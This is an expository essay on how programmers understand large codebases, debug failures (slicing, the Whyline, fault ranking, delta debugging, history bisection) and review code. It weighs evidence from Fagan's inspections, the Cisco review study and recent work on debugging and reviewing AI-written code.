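The evidence is better for ease of change than for ease of understanding. Anyone can check the table against the two designs, but the claim that people could understand the second design one module at a time was Parnas's "subjective judgment". The program was also small, a week or two of work for a good programmer. Information hiding is hard to get right even in a program that small. Parnas admitted that his shifting module unnecessarily fixed the order of the shifted versions, which ruled out some ways of building the program.

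Professionals do work the way he recommended. Levy's interviewees distinguished black-box comprehension, knowing what a part does, from white-box comprehension, knowing how the part works. They preferred black-box comprehension whenever it was enough, and some judged a design by how little of it they had to understand.

### Correct parts and a faulty whole

Suppose an online shop has a stock module with two functions. One, available, gives the number of copies of an item that are left. The other, take, subtracts one from that number. A separate orders module uses them:

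```
if available(item) > 0:
    take(item)
    accept(order)
```

Both functions do what their descriptions promise, and the orders module checks the stock before it accepts anything. If orders arrive one at a time, the shop never sells more than it has. But a busy shop handles several orders at once. When only one copy is left, this can happen:

| Step | Order A | Order B | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
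| 1 | available gives 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | available gives 1 | 1 |
| 3 | take | | 0 |
| 4 | | take | −1 |

The shop accepts both orders and sells a copy it doesn't have. A reader who checks either module against its description will find no fault, because whether the shop oversells depends on both modules and on when they run. The number of copies left is shared state, a value that several parts of a program can read or change, so it can change between order A's check and its subtraction. The stock module's description is accurate but doesn't mention this.

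Two checks and two subtractions can occur in six sequences if each check comes before its own subtraction. The shop oversells in the four where both checks come before either subtraction. The gap between a check and its subtraction may last less than a millisecond, so a test will rarely produce one of those four. If each purchase took ten steps, there would be 184,756 possible sequences. Dijkstra had noticed the same difficulty with interrupts, signals that make a machine switch tasks at moments nobody can predict or reproduce.

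Abstraction can also fix the problem. The stock module could provide a single function that checks and subtracts in one indivisible step, and then whoever writes the orders module could safely ignore the timing. But someone first has to realise that the two steps belong together, which means thinking about both modules at once.

This can also happen for reasons other than timing. In Parnas's second design, a function called ITH finds a given entry in the alphabetical list, but only after another function, ALPH, has run. If a later programmer let users add lines after ALPH had run, ITH could keep returning entries from the old list. Parnas wrote in his description that ALPH must run first, but a programmer who saw only the functions' names and inputs would not learn this.

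Many real descriptions are incomplete or out of date. Levy's interviewees wanted documentation because code doesn't show all its authors' assumptions, but several avoided relying on documentation because it falls behind as the code changes. One interviewee said that using a function without reading its documentation is mostly guessing. Another pointed out that making a program faster can require knowing how it lays out data in memory, which abstraction is supposed to hide.

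People do find and repair such faults, so these failures don't restore the strict claim. But they show why a program's length is a poor guide to how much of it a reader must understand. A ten-line change may depend on a part of the system that its reader had no reason to open. How much protection abstraction gives depends on how often that happens, which neither Dijkstra nor Parnas measured.

### Naur's theory and what text leaves out

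A complete description of what every part of a program does would still not explain why the program is designed as it is. Knowing the reasons is part of what Naur called the theory of a program. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who said a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain how its parts correspond to things in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and find a good way to meet a new demand.

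Naur's case depends most on the third ability. Programmers can usually make a change in several correct ways, but some fit the design and others are patches that make later changes harder. To choose well, they have to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur believed that people recognise such similarities as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria that anyone could write down. New programmers therefore have to work alongside people who already have the theory. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised a team that inherits a program without its authors to consider writing a new one.

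His compiler case gives this some support. A second team extended the compiler with the original developers' advice, and other programmers later took it over without that help. About ten years after the second team's work, the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it useless.

Naur's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. The second team did get a working compiler, and the people who judged that its early proposals would ruin the compiler's structure had designed that structure themselves. Naur knew of both cases from his own experience or from people directly involved, and neither shows whether a team with better documents, or more time to study them, would have done as well without advice. The cases show that particular documents were inadequate for particular readers, but not that every document would be. Naur complained that people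 recommended programming methods without controlled experiments, but his own evidence also lacks them.

Naur's argument about similarity is also insufficient, because people learn to recognise tunes from examples, and a program contains many examples of how its programmers solved problems. A reply to Naur on the blog *Holding A Theory* argues that the theory is "not wholly intransmissible", because people can learn part of it from the program. Naur made a similar concession when he wrote that a new team might, with great effort, build a theory of an old program, though this theory could differ from the original and conflict with the code.

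It therefore seems that text preserves some of the understanding and that recovering the rest is slow and unreliable. How much this matters depends on the task. One of Levy's interviewees described parts of a system in which programmers could still fix bugs, but nobody understood the thinking behind the design any more. Levy found that developers want this deeper knowledge for major changes and complex bugs, and that teams lose it when people leave. Naur also assumed that somebody had the theory to begin with, which may not be true of code written by an AI system.

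### How teams divide the understanding

Levy's interviewees estimated that only one or two programmers in each team understand the whole system, in some cases as few as 10–15% of its developers. In a typical project, each team looks after one part, and its technical leader knows enough about the rest to deal with the other teams. In very large systems, it may take several people together to understand the whole.

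These are estimates from 11 people, several of whom worked for the same companies, and Levy did not test what anyone's colleagues knew. The way a company organises the work may also affect how much of the system its developers understand. One interviewee described a project in which each team built complete features across all parts of the system. Most of its developers had a basic understanding of the whole, but fewer could handle complicated problems that ran through it.

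Everyone else relies on trust for much of the code. Some interviewees judged outside software by its popularity or its author, and then learned only how to use it. Programmers can rely on tests in a similar way, changing unfamiliar code and then running the tests to see whether anything else has broken. One interviewee called this an "automation of understanding", but others did not recommend it. Tests would not protect the shop in the example unless someone had already thought of two customers ordering the last copy at the same time, and the people most likely to think of that are the one or two who know both modules.

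## Debugging: from a failure back to its cause

Debugging means working back from a failure to the fault that caused it, then repairing the fault. Programmers can leave most of a large system unread while it works, but when it fails, the cause may lie in code that nobody on the team has opened for years.

### How a fault becomes a failure

The program find, a standard tool on Linux, lists the files that meet a condition. A user who wants files changed less than two days ago adds the option "-mtime -2". A plus sign means more than two days ago, and no sign means exactly two. One version of find ignored the signs. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, asked professional programmers to diagnose and repair this fault and 26 other real ones. The failure came about in four steps:

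1. The fault is in a function that reads the sign. The function also moves a marker, which records the program's place in the option, forward by one character.
2. The program calls this function twice. After the first call, the marker points to the 2 instead of the minus sign. Part of the program's state, the values it holds at a given moment, is now wrong.
3. The second call finds a digit where the sign should be and concludes that the user wants files exactly two days old. The error has spread from the marker to the search condition.
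4. The program searches with this condition and prints the wrong files. This is the failure, and the first sign of trouble that a user can see.

The steps can be much further apart. One fault in grep, a program that searches text, corrupted data in memory, and the program crashed later in a distant part of the code. The fault was a single wrong operator, but the programmers in the experiment rated it among the four hardest to diagnose.

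### The debugging loop

Programmers trace a failure back to its cause by testing hypotheses. When a test rules one out, they form another.

| Step | In the find example | What the programmer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Create files of different ages and run the same search | The input, version and settings that led to the failure |
| Form a hypothesis | Perhaps the program loses the minus sign | Knowledge of the code and of similar faults |
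| Test the hypothesis | Print the marker before each call | A prediction of what the marker should be, and a memory of which ideas are already ruled out |
| Locate the fault | Find the line that moves the marker | The chain of values from the output back to that line |
| Repair the fault | Put the marker back after the first call | A prediction of what the change will do for every other input |

A typical diagnosis in the experiment by Böhme and colleagues referred to ten statements in three or four separate places, often in different functions and files. That would fit within Cowan's estimate of working memory only if the programmer can treat each place as one chunk. The programmer first has to find those places, and *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) reports that programmers usually guess the cause wrongly and spend considerable time in unrelated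 code.

Where programmers start debugging depends on the failure. A crash gives them a line to work back from, and the programmers studied by Böhme and colleagues reasoned backwards in 55 of 137 accounts of crashes. An endless loop has no line where the program stopped, and in 26 of 45 accounts of such loops they followed the program forwards. They relied least on memories of earlier repairs, perhaps because the code was new to them.

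Hu, Santiesteban and colleagues, in *Towards a Cognitive Model of Dynamic Debugging*, looked for signs of these stages in the brain. Their 28 participants, 27 students and one professional, wore caps that tracked blood oxygen with near-infrared light. In 50 minutes, each debugged six to 13 Python programs of about nine to 14 lines. The screen showed only the task, the code or the output at any one time, so the researchers could tell when one stage ended and the next began.

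| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Reading the task | 26.4 s |
| Locating the fault | 63.7 s |
| Editing the code | 40.7 s |
| Running the program | 5.9 s |
| Reading the output | 19.2 s |

An area on the right side of the brain associated with working memory was significantly more active than at rest only while participants read the output. Hu and colleagues suggest that participants were stepping through the code in their heads to explain the result. The display may have added to the load on working memory, because it hid the code whenever the output was on screen.

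The experiment provides little evidence about how people locate faults. The researchers made each fault by deleting one line and marked the gap with dashes, which removed most of the searching. They found no significant brain activity above rest while participants located the fault, although this stage took the longest. When the researchers replaced a variable's name with an unsuitable or invented word, language areas of the brain became more active during editing, but participants were not significantly slower or less successful at debugging.

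### How often professionals repair a fault wrongly

In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, 11 professionals and one researcher worked on faults in find and grep, unfamiliar programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. They received a short bug report and a failing test for each fault, so they didn't have to work out how to reproduce the failure. The experimenters asked them to spend about 45 minutes on each fault.

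On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis. Of their 290 repairs, 282 (97%) passed the test that had failed before, but on review, two of the researchers judged only 182 of the 290 (63%) correct.

| Problem with the repair | Number |
|---|---|
| It broke something that had worked | 60 |
| It fixed only some of the cases | 22 |
| It removed the symptom but not the cause | 19 |
| It changed something that should have stayed the same, such as an outside library | 7 |

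One wrong repair to the `find` program put the marker back only if the program had read a minus sign. After that repair, `find` could search for files less than two days old, but searches for files more than two days old still failed.

About three quarters of the wrong repairs broke something else or left some cases unfixed. These programmers could usually explain why the program had failed, but they often didn't foresee what their change would do for other inputs. This supports the premise that correcting a program requires prediction as well as diagnosis. Passing a single test is also weak evidence that a repair is correct, since at least 100 of the 282 repairs that passed were wrong.

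People who know the codebase would probably do better, and on most teams a colleague would review the repair before anyone used it. But the 63% figure is still useful when judging repairs by AI systems, because it shows that professionals also get many wrong.

### Is debugging twice as hard as writing?

The best-known remark about debugging is in the second chapter of the 1978 edition of *The Elements of Programming Style*, where Brian Kernighan and P. J. Plauger wrote, "Everyone knows that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program". They then asked how someone who is "as clever as you can be" when writing a program will ever debug it. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Alex Groce calls the passage perhaps the greatest quotation in software engineering.

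Kernighan's original remark is a question, but a version that circulates online is worded as a proof that a programmer who writes code as cleverly as possible is "by definition, not smart enough" to debug it. Linus Åkesson's essay *Kernighan's lever* compares the two versions and leaves open whether Kernighan wrote the online one.

If the remark is true, the reasoning runs as follows. Suppose writing a program takes an amount of skill w, so debugging it takes 2w, and the programmer has skill S. They can debug the program only if

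2w ≤ S

which means that w can be at most half of S. This is Dijkstra's advice to avoid clever tricks with a number attached. It assumes that the fault is as hard to find as the program was to write, that the programmer works without help and that their skill doesn't grow. Åkesson rejects the last assumption. *Kernighan's lever* points out that programmers come to use techniques easily that would have baffled them when they were younger, because they have practised.

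Kernighan and Plauger offered the two-to-one ratio as common knowledge, not as a measurement. In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, participants reported taking an average of 32 minutes to diagnose a fault and 16 minutes to repair it. This ratio is also two to one, but it compares two parts of debugging, and the participants had not written the programs.

To measure this properly, people would have to write programs and then debug them, and the result would depend heavily on the faults and the people. In a pilot for the same experiment, students who rated themselves advanced or expert took about eight hours per repair. A professional in the main study worked through 27 faults in 21.5 hours, or about 48 minutes each. Because repair times vary this much, "twice as hard" is better treated as a warning than as a fixed ratio.

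### Program slicing and "why" questions

Mark Weiser's method of program slicing, from around 1980, shortens the search by removing code that cannot have affected a wrong value. The program below prints the average and highest marks from a list.

```
1   total = 0
2   count = 0
3   highest = 0
4   for mark in marks:
5       total = total + mark
6       count = count + 1
7       if mark > highest:
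8           highest = mark
9   print(total / count)
10  print(highest)
```

Suppose line 10 prints the wrong number. The algorithm is:

1. Start from the wrong value, which here is highest at line 10.
2. Add every line that could have set this value (lines 3 and 8), and every condition or loop that decides whether those lines run (lines 7 and 4).
3. Repeat step 2 for each value that the added lines use.
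4. Stop when a round adds no new lines.

The slice contains lines 3, 4, 7 and 8, so the programmer can ignore the calculation of the average. A later variant, dynamic slicing, keeps only the lines that affected the value in one particular run.

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, explain why programmers rarely use slicing tools. In most realistic programs the slice is too large to be useful, and even dynamic slices are often fairly large. Slicing also cannot point to a line that is missing. In one example, if the programmer had forgotten two lines, the slice would contain only one line, and the programmer would have to work out what else should be there.

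The early experiments that Parnin and Orso review give little evidence that slicing helps with code too long to read, which is its purpose. The experiments were small and their results mixed. A slicing tool didn't help people debug a 100-line program, but a printout of a narrower kind of slice helped them find some of the faults in a 25-line program. In another experiment, slicing made no significant difference for six students working with programs of about 400 lines, though it helped with some much shorter programs.

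Ko and Myers had more success by letting programmers trace a failure back to its cause one step at a time. Their tool, the Whyline, records a run of a program and lets the user click on part of the output to ask why it looks as it does. In one example, a drawing program paints a line in the wrong colour. The user clicks on the line, asks why it has that colour, and follows the answers back to the code that sets the colour, which uses the green slider's value for blue.

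To test the Whyline, Ko and Myers gave two real bug reports from a 150,000-line program to 20 master's students who didn't know its code. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used the same interface with a conventional debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines. Everyone had 30 minutes per report.

| Task | Successful with the Whyline | Successful with the debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Find the code for a checkbox that should be removed | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
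| Find out why a list omits a class that has the same name as another | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ko and Myers report that the Whyline group was also twice as fast on the checkbox task, but that task required little diagnosis because the students only had to find the right code. The missing-class task was a better test of debugging, and six of the ten Whyline users failed it. Even those who found the right code took considerable time to understand what was wrong. Ko and Myers conclude that the tool helps people find the faulty method but doesn't explain why it is faulty, because it has no information about what the program is supposed to do.

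Neither group could edit the program, which may have exaggerated the difference, since programmers often debug by changing the code to see what happens.

### Ranked lists of suspect lines

Another kind of tool compares tests that pass with tests that fail. Let F be the share of failing tests that run a given line, and P the share of passing tests that run it. Tarantula, the tool that Parnin and Orso chose for their experiment, scores each line as

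F / (F + P)

If every failing test runs a line but only a quarter of passing tests do, the line scores 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The programmer gets a list of lines with the highest scores first.

Parnin and Orso asked 24 graduate students to find one fault in the game Tetris (about 2,400 lines) and another in NanoXML, a program that reads structured text files (about 4,400 lines). For one task, each student had a list of program statements ranked by how likely they were to be faulty. For the other, they had only ordinary tools. On average, the list made no significant difference to the time either task took. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the list solved the Tetris task in 8 minutes 51 seconds, compared with 14 minutes 28 seconds for those without it. The list gave no such advantage on NanoXML, the harder task.

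Ten further students had the list for both tasks. For some of them, the researchers moved the faulty line from 7th to 35th place in Tetris and from 83rd to 16th in NanoXML. Neither change had a significant effect, though ten people are too few to rule one out. Position might matter little because students jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own hypothesis, as seen in the logs from the main experiment. Of the ten who clicked on the faulty line, nine didn't recognise the fault and kept using the list for about ten minutes on average.

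The list may also have helped students correct the fault itself. Some students without it stopped the Tetris failure by changing the code that rotates the pieces and left the faulty setting in place. No student with the list did this.

In *Enlightened Debugging*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested a more interactive tool, which uses the programmer's feedback to narrow the search. The 24 participants found more of the four faults when they used it, and found them faster. This fits the Whyline results and suggests that programmers benefit more from help tracing the cause than from a list of places to look.

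### Shrinking the input that fails

Many of the participants studied by Böhme and colleagues changed the failing input until the program worked, then compared the two runs. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller developed around 1999, automates this idea. It searches for a small part of the input that still causes the failure:

1. Divide the input into two parts.
2. Test each part alone. If one causes the failure, keep only that part and return to step 1.
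3. Otherwise, test the input with each part removed in turn. If the failure still occurs, discard the removed part and continue from step 2 with the parts that are left.
4. Otherwise, divide the input into twice as many parts and return to step 2. Stop when each part is a single item and the program needs all of them to fail.

Suppose an online shop's program crashes on a file of eight orders, but only because orders 3 and 6 come from the same customer. The main tests would be:

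| Orders in the file | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No crash |
| Each pair alone: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 | No crash |
| 3–8 | Crash, so discard 1 and 2 |
| 3–6 | Crash, so discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Crash, so discard 4 |
| 3 and 6 | Crash, so discard 5 |
| 3 alone, then 6 alone | No crash, so stop |

The programmer now has two orders to examine instead of eight, or 8,000, and the machine found them without anyone reading the code. The result is minimal in that removing any single item makes the failure disappear, although a different, smaller set might also cause it. If one item is responsible, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In the worst case it grows with the square of the length, which means about a million tests for 1,000 items.

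The method needs an automatic way to recognise the failure. A file cut in half may crash the program for an unrelated reason, such as a missing last line, and the search would then isolate the input that causes that crash instead. The method also finds only what triggers a failure, not the fault in the code. From the two orders, the programmer can tell that the code for repeat customers is a good place to look, but still has to find the mistake there.

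### Searching a program's history

Teams keep every past version of their code, so if a program used to work, they can look for the change that broke it. Reading 1,000 changes would take days or weeks. Binary search needs about ten tests:

1. Take a version that works and a later one that fails.
2. Test the version halfway between them.
3. If it fails, the change that broke the program came earlier, so search the first half. If it works, search the second half.
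4. Repeat until only one change is left.

Each test halves the number of changes that could have caused the failure, and 2^10 = 1,024, so ten tests are enough for 1,000 changes. One million changes would take 20. The programmer needs to know only whether each version works, and a script can usually check that.

The search becomes unreliable when a test can give the wrong result. Suppose a failure appears in one run out of five. A programmer who runs each version once will judge four out of five faulty versions to be working, and each mistake sends the search into the wrong half. To keep the chance of missing the failure in a faulty version below 1%, they have to run each version up to 21 times, because 0.8^21 is about 0.009. Testing ten versions would then take up to 210 runs.

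Some failures are much rarer. The shop sells its last copy twice only when two orders arrive at almost the same time. If nobody can reproduce this on demand, neither history search nor delta debugging will work. Even adding a line that prints a value can change the timing enough to hide the failure. The programmer then has to use the code and any records of the failure to work out what sequence of events could have caused it, which again relies on memory and knowledge.

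History search can also mislead when a fault depends on more than one change. Suppose change 200 gave the shop separate functions to check the stock and to reduce it, and change 700 let it handle several orders at once. The shop first oversells after change 700, so a search with a reliable test will identify that change. But the best repair may be to combine the two functions from change 200. Delta debugging can search combinations of changes as well as parts of an input, so it could in principle find both changes. In practice, many of the combinations it tries won't run, because later changes build on earlier ones.

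A very large change causes a simpler problem. If the search ends at a pull request of 5,000 lines, the programmer still has to examine all of them.

### Debugging with AI, and debugging what AI wrote

A coding agent can run tests, print values and search a project's history, so it can carry out much of the debugging loop itself. Böhme and colleagues ran an experiment with participants in 2015 and 2016, and for the median fault, only a quarter of them believed that a machine would ever be able to repair it reliably. Teams now give such repairs to AI systems, so that doubt looks too strong. But the participants' main reason for it still matters. Without a complete specification, a tool can't determine what the program should do. For example, the code of find alone doesn't show whether "-2" should mean less than two days ago.

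AI help doesn't always make people better at debugging. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without a language model solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions than those with one. The model seemed to save some time on easier tasks, but several participants got stuck in what the paper calls "hallucination loops", spending too long on the model's plausible but wrong hypotheses. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result might be different now. A better model should suggest fewer wrong causes, but a person who can't judge its suggestions would still have trouble with the wrong ones that remain.

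People also have to debug code that an AI system wrote. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), 31.7% of the projects that coding agents produced needed manual debugging, which took about 15 minutes per failed project. The paper breaks this time down as

T(debug) = T(understand) + n × (T(identify) + T(fix)) + T(verify)

where n is the number of times a person has to go round the loop, typically two or three when the code relies on outside packages it doesn't declare. But undeclared packages caused only 10.5% of the failures, while errors in the generated code itself caused 52.6%. The paper argues that such code is harder to debug because people have to reconstruct the model's intent without a record of its design reasons. That is plausible, and it recalls Naur's point about programs that have lost their authors, but the 15-minute figure doesn't test it, because there is no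 matching figure for code that people wrote.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies that offer more direct evidence. From interviews with developers, Starr and Storey concluded that AI tools make work easier at first and then harder, when developers must debug code they didn't write. Sankaranarayanan compared people who built software with unrestricted AI help and people who used AI in a more structured way. The groups were equally productive at first, but in later maintenance tasks without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77% of the time and the structured group 39%. The difference may reflect lost practice as well as unfamiliar code.

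Kernighan and Plauger's warning applies to AI-written code in a different way, because the author's cleverness no longer limits the person who debugs it. O'Reilly's *The Real Problem with Software Development*, an opinion piece from the time of the language model Claude 2, warned against code too clever for people to debug, at least until AI systems could debug it. So far the evidence doesn't point to excessive cleverness. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three language models was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code, but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities.

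How much debugging AI-written code will need is also uncertain. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that bugs were widespread. Wrong behaviour was among the most frequently reported problems, and some of the more complex faults still needed a person to fix them. But *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested newer, agent-written versions of Linux utilities with random input and found that they were typically as reliable as the latest human-written versions, and often more so. Such tests usually detect only crashes and programs that stop responding. They would have missed the fault in find, because the program ran normally but printed the wrong files.

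## What human reviewers find in other people's code

A programmer who is debugging knows that something is wrong and can usually see it fail. A reviewer reads a proposed change before anyone depends on it and has to judge, without such evidence, whether it contains a fault at all. Reviewers' recall, the share of faults they find, is hard to measure on a real project because nobody knows how many faults the code contained.

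### Fagan's inspections

Code review became a formal procedure at IBM in the 1970s, when Michael Fagan had teams inspect programs before anyone tested them. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, recommended a team of four: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who runs the meeting and preferably comes from another project. An inspection of code has four steps:

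1. **Preparation.** Each member studies the code alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
2. **Inspection.** One member, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud and covers every branch at least once. The others look for errors, and the moderator records them. The team doesn't search for solutions.
3. **Rework.** The author repairs the errors.
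4. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks the repairs. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

For systems software, such as operating systems, Fagan gave speeds of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. A change of 400 lines would therefore take each person

400 / 125 + 400 / 150 ≈ 5.9 hours

and the whole team more than 23 hours, before anyone repaired anything. Fagan advised against meetings of more than two hours, because most teams then found fewer errors, although they recovered after doing something else for a while.

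Fagan measured recall as the share of a product's existing errors that an inspection found. His best result came from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, and tests of the individual parts found another eight. No more errors appeared in acceptance tests or six months of use, so Fagan put the inspections' recall at 82%. In a systems project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

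These figures probably overstate how many faults people find by reading code. The total includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so a fault that stayed hidden through six months of use would not lower the figures. Both figures also combine two inspections, one of the design and one of the code, and each alone found fewer errors. Some of the errors counted were minor. Fagan's sample report lists a comment that needs expanding alongside a check that the program performs one time too few.

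Fagan also used recall to estimate how many errors an inspection had missed. If a team with recall r finds k errors, the number left is

k × (1 − r) / r

A team that finds ten errors leaves about two behind if its recall is 82%, but 20 if its recall is one third. A team rarely knows its own recall, so it usually can't tell from the number of errors it found whether the code is nearly clean or still full of faults.

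Fagan justified the expense of inspections by arguing that errors cost 10 to 100 times as much to repair late in a project as early. Porter and colleagues, who ran controlled experiments on inspections in industry, called the usual form of this argument simplistic, partly because it leaves out how much inspections delay the schedule.

### What the reviewer of a pull request sees

Most teams now use a lighter form of review. One or a few colleagues read a pull request when they have time, without a meeting, and write comments next to particular lines. The web page shows them the author's description and the diff, a display of the lines that the change adds or removes. Plus signs mark the new lines in this change to the online shop's stock module:

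```
  def available(item):
+     if item.is_download:
+         return -1    # no limit on copies
      return copies[item]
```

Downloads never run out, so the author has chosen −1 to mean "no limit", and the new lines match the comment. But the orders module accepts an order only if available(item) is more than 0, so the shop will now refuse every order for a download. The diff doesn't show this because the pull request doesn't change the orders module.

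To find the fault, a reviewer has to search for other code that uses this function, open the orders module and compare the two. Each step is easy and puts little load on working memory, but it is hard to realise that the search is needed. Fagan's procedure had two safeguards against such oversights. His checklist had reviewers check whether the program correctly handles everything that a call returns, and he suggested inviting the programmers of any code that interacts with the code under inspection.

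The diff also does not show why the author chose this solution, which alternatives they rejected or how the program behaves when it runs. According to earlier research summarised in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), understanding the code is a central difficulty of review, and reviewers often need context to be thorough.

Researchers can plant faults in code so that they know how many there are to find, as Oertel, Klünder and Hebig did. Their participants found about two thirds of the faults in unfamiliar code, but the participants knew that faults were there and had little code to search. A reviewer of a pull request may be looking at hundreds of lines with nothing wrong.

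### What reviews change in practice

Records of working teams show what reviewers comment on, but not what they miss. The best-known research comes from Microsoft. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues for handing review over to AI systems, cites Bacchelli and Bird's work there for four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing a common style, spreading knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of how the code is changing. Finding defects was a primary motive, but most comments concerned style, small improvements or the author's intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, went further and concluded that reviews "do not find bugs". Monperrus takes "bugs" to mean deep faults in a program's logic, and reports that Czerwonka and colleagues saw the main value of review in shared knowledge and code that is easier to maintain.

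Beller and colleagues classified the changes that authors make in response to review. According to Khojah and colleagues, only 15% of those changes affected what the program does, and the rest improved its structure or documentation. More recent data from open-source projects show a similar pattern. To build a test for AI reviewers, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, sampled 8,639 discussions that human reviewers had started, after removing very short and rejected comments. A language model sorted the discussions, and only 865, one in ten, concerned a bug that the author went on to fix.

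These percentages measure the share of review comments that concern faults, not recall, which is the share of faults that reviewers find. If a change contains one fault and nine places where the code could be clearer, a perfect reviewer would make ten comments, and only 10% of them would concern a fault. The share may be low partly because few faults are left by the time of review. Fagan's teams inspected code that had just compiled for the first time, whereas the author of a pull request has often run the tests already. Faults that survive the tests are also likely to be harder to find.

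Other evidence suggests that review does reduce faults. Yang and colleagues cite research in which greater participation in review was associated with fewer defects after release. Review may not be the cause, since teams that take it seriously may also test more carefully. But review could still reduce faults even if reviewers seldom spot a deep one. Programmers may check their work better when they know a colleague will read it, and those who learned how the code works by reviewing it may make fewer mistakes in their own changes.

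### The Cisco study

The most common advice about code review is to keep each change below 200 to 400 lines and to stop after about an hour. Much of it comes from a ten-month study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006, in which 50 developers did 2,500 reviews of changes to MeetingPlace, a conferencing product. They used a review tool from Smart Bear, which also analysed the data and had an interest in showing that reviews with its tool worked well.

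Smart Bear measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which quotes the study, the tool's own defect records were not reliable enough, so the researchers picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of the reviews found none.

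Small changes had the highest defect densities. Brodzinski's *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* quotes the study's finding that no review of more than 250 lines produced more than 37 defects per 1,000 lines. Arithmetic explains some of that contrast. One defect in a ten-line change gives a density of 100 per 1,000 lines, while a 500-line change needs 50 defects to reach the same density. Small changes will therefore produce more extreme values even if reviewers are equally good at all sizes.

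Density also fell as reviewers read faster. Those who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour found more than the average, and 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found less. But the number of defects found per hour stayed roughly constant, at about 15. If a reviewer finds r defects an hour and reads v lines an hour, the density is

1,000 × r / v

| Reading speed | Defects per 1,000 lines at 15 an hour |
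|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 100 |
| 300 lines an hour | 50 |
| 500 lines an hour | 30 |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 15 |

A reviewer who reads the same code twice as fast could find half as many defects, even without mental overload, because they spend half as long on it.

The effect of size is harder to explain. In an article for CMCrossroads, Smart Bear attributed it to time, since a reviewer who doesn't want to spend weeks on a large change will do a worse job on each file. Yet Conley reports that the study found no clear relation between the size of a change and the speed of reading. If reading speed and defects found per hour were both independent of size, defect density would be too. The study mentions a few especially high hourly rates among the small reviews, which may account for part of the discrepancy.

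The one-hour limit has weaker support than the limits on size and speed. The CMCrossroads article argues that reviewers should stop after an hour because they should read no more than 400 lines at once and no faster than 400 lines an hour. But those two rules imply that 400 lines should take *at least* an hour, and someone who spends three hours on 300 lines breaks neither. The article adds that other studies support the limit and that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes. That is plausible, but Fagan's experience at IBM suggested a limit of two hours.

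Fagan's figures also cast doubt on a universal speed limit. The Aetna team, whose recall was 82%, inspected code at 539 statements an hour, slightly above Smart Bear's maximum of 500 lines. But its members had first prepared at 709 statements an hour, so each person covered about 306 statements an hour across both stages.

Another result shows how ambiguous defect density is. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found very few defects. The authors might have corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear examined a sample of these reviews and concluded that the notes helped, because reviewers disagreed with them and raised other questions. Conley was unconvinced and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in lines that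 the author had explained, which the study didn't report.

### The drop from 87% to 28%

Programmers now circulate a more dramatic claim that reviewers detect 87% of defects in pull requests under 100 lines but only 28% in those over 1,000. The newsletter Tech Trenches attributes these figures to the Cisco study. Octopus' *AI Made Your PRs 33% Bigger. Reviews Got Worse*, a blog post from a company that sells automated review, repeats them without a source.

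The Cisco study could not have produced these percentages, because it didn't establish how many faults reviewers missed. It does report that 87% of fast reviews had below-average defect density. Somebody may have misread that figure, but this would not explain the 28%. The claim remains untraced, so it is not good evidence of how much reviewers miss.

Newer data suggest more modestly that large changes get less scrutiny per line. Graphite's *Reviewers are 4.5x more likely to request changes on larger PRs* reports that reviewers asked for changes in 2% of pull requests under 50 lines and 9.4% of those between 1,001 and 2,000 lines. If every 50 lines carried an independent 2% chance of such a request, the figure for 1,500 lines would be

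1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

The gap between 45% and 9.4% is consistent with reviewers skimming large changes, but large pull requests may also contain more renaming, generated code and other routine material that deserves fewer objections. Graphite also sells review tools, and a request for changes doesn't always mean the reviewer found a fault.

### How much depends on the reviewer's mind

The clearest sign of a mental limit is the fatigue that Fagan observed. The same teams, reviewing the same code, found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after a change of activity. A longer meeting would not have helped much.

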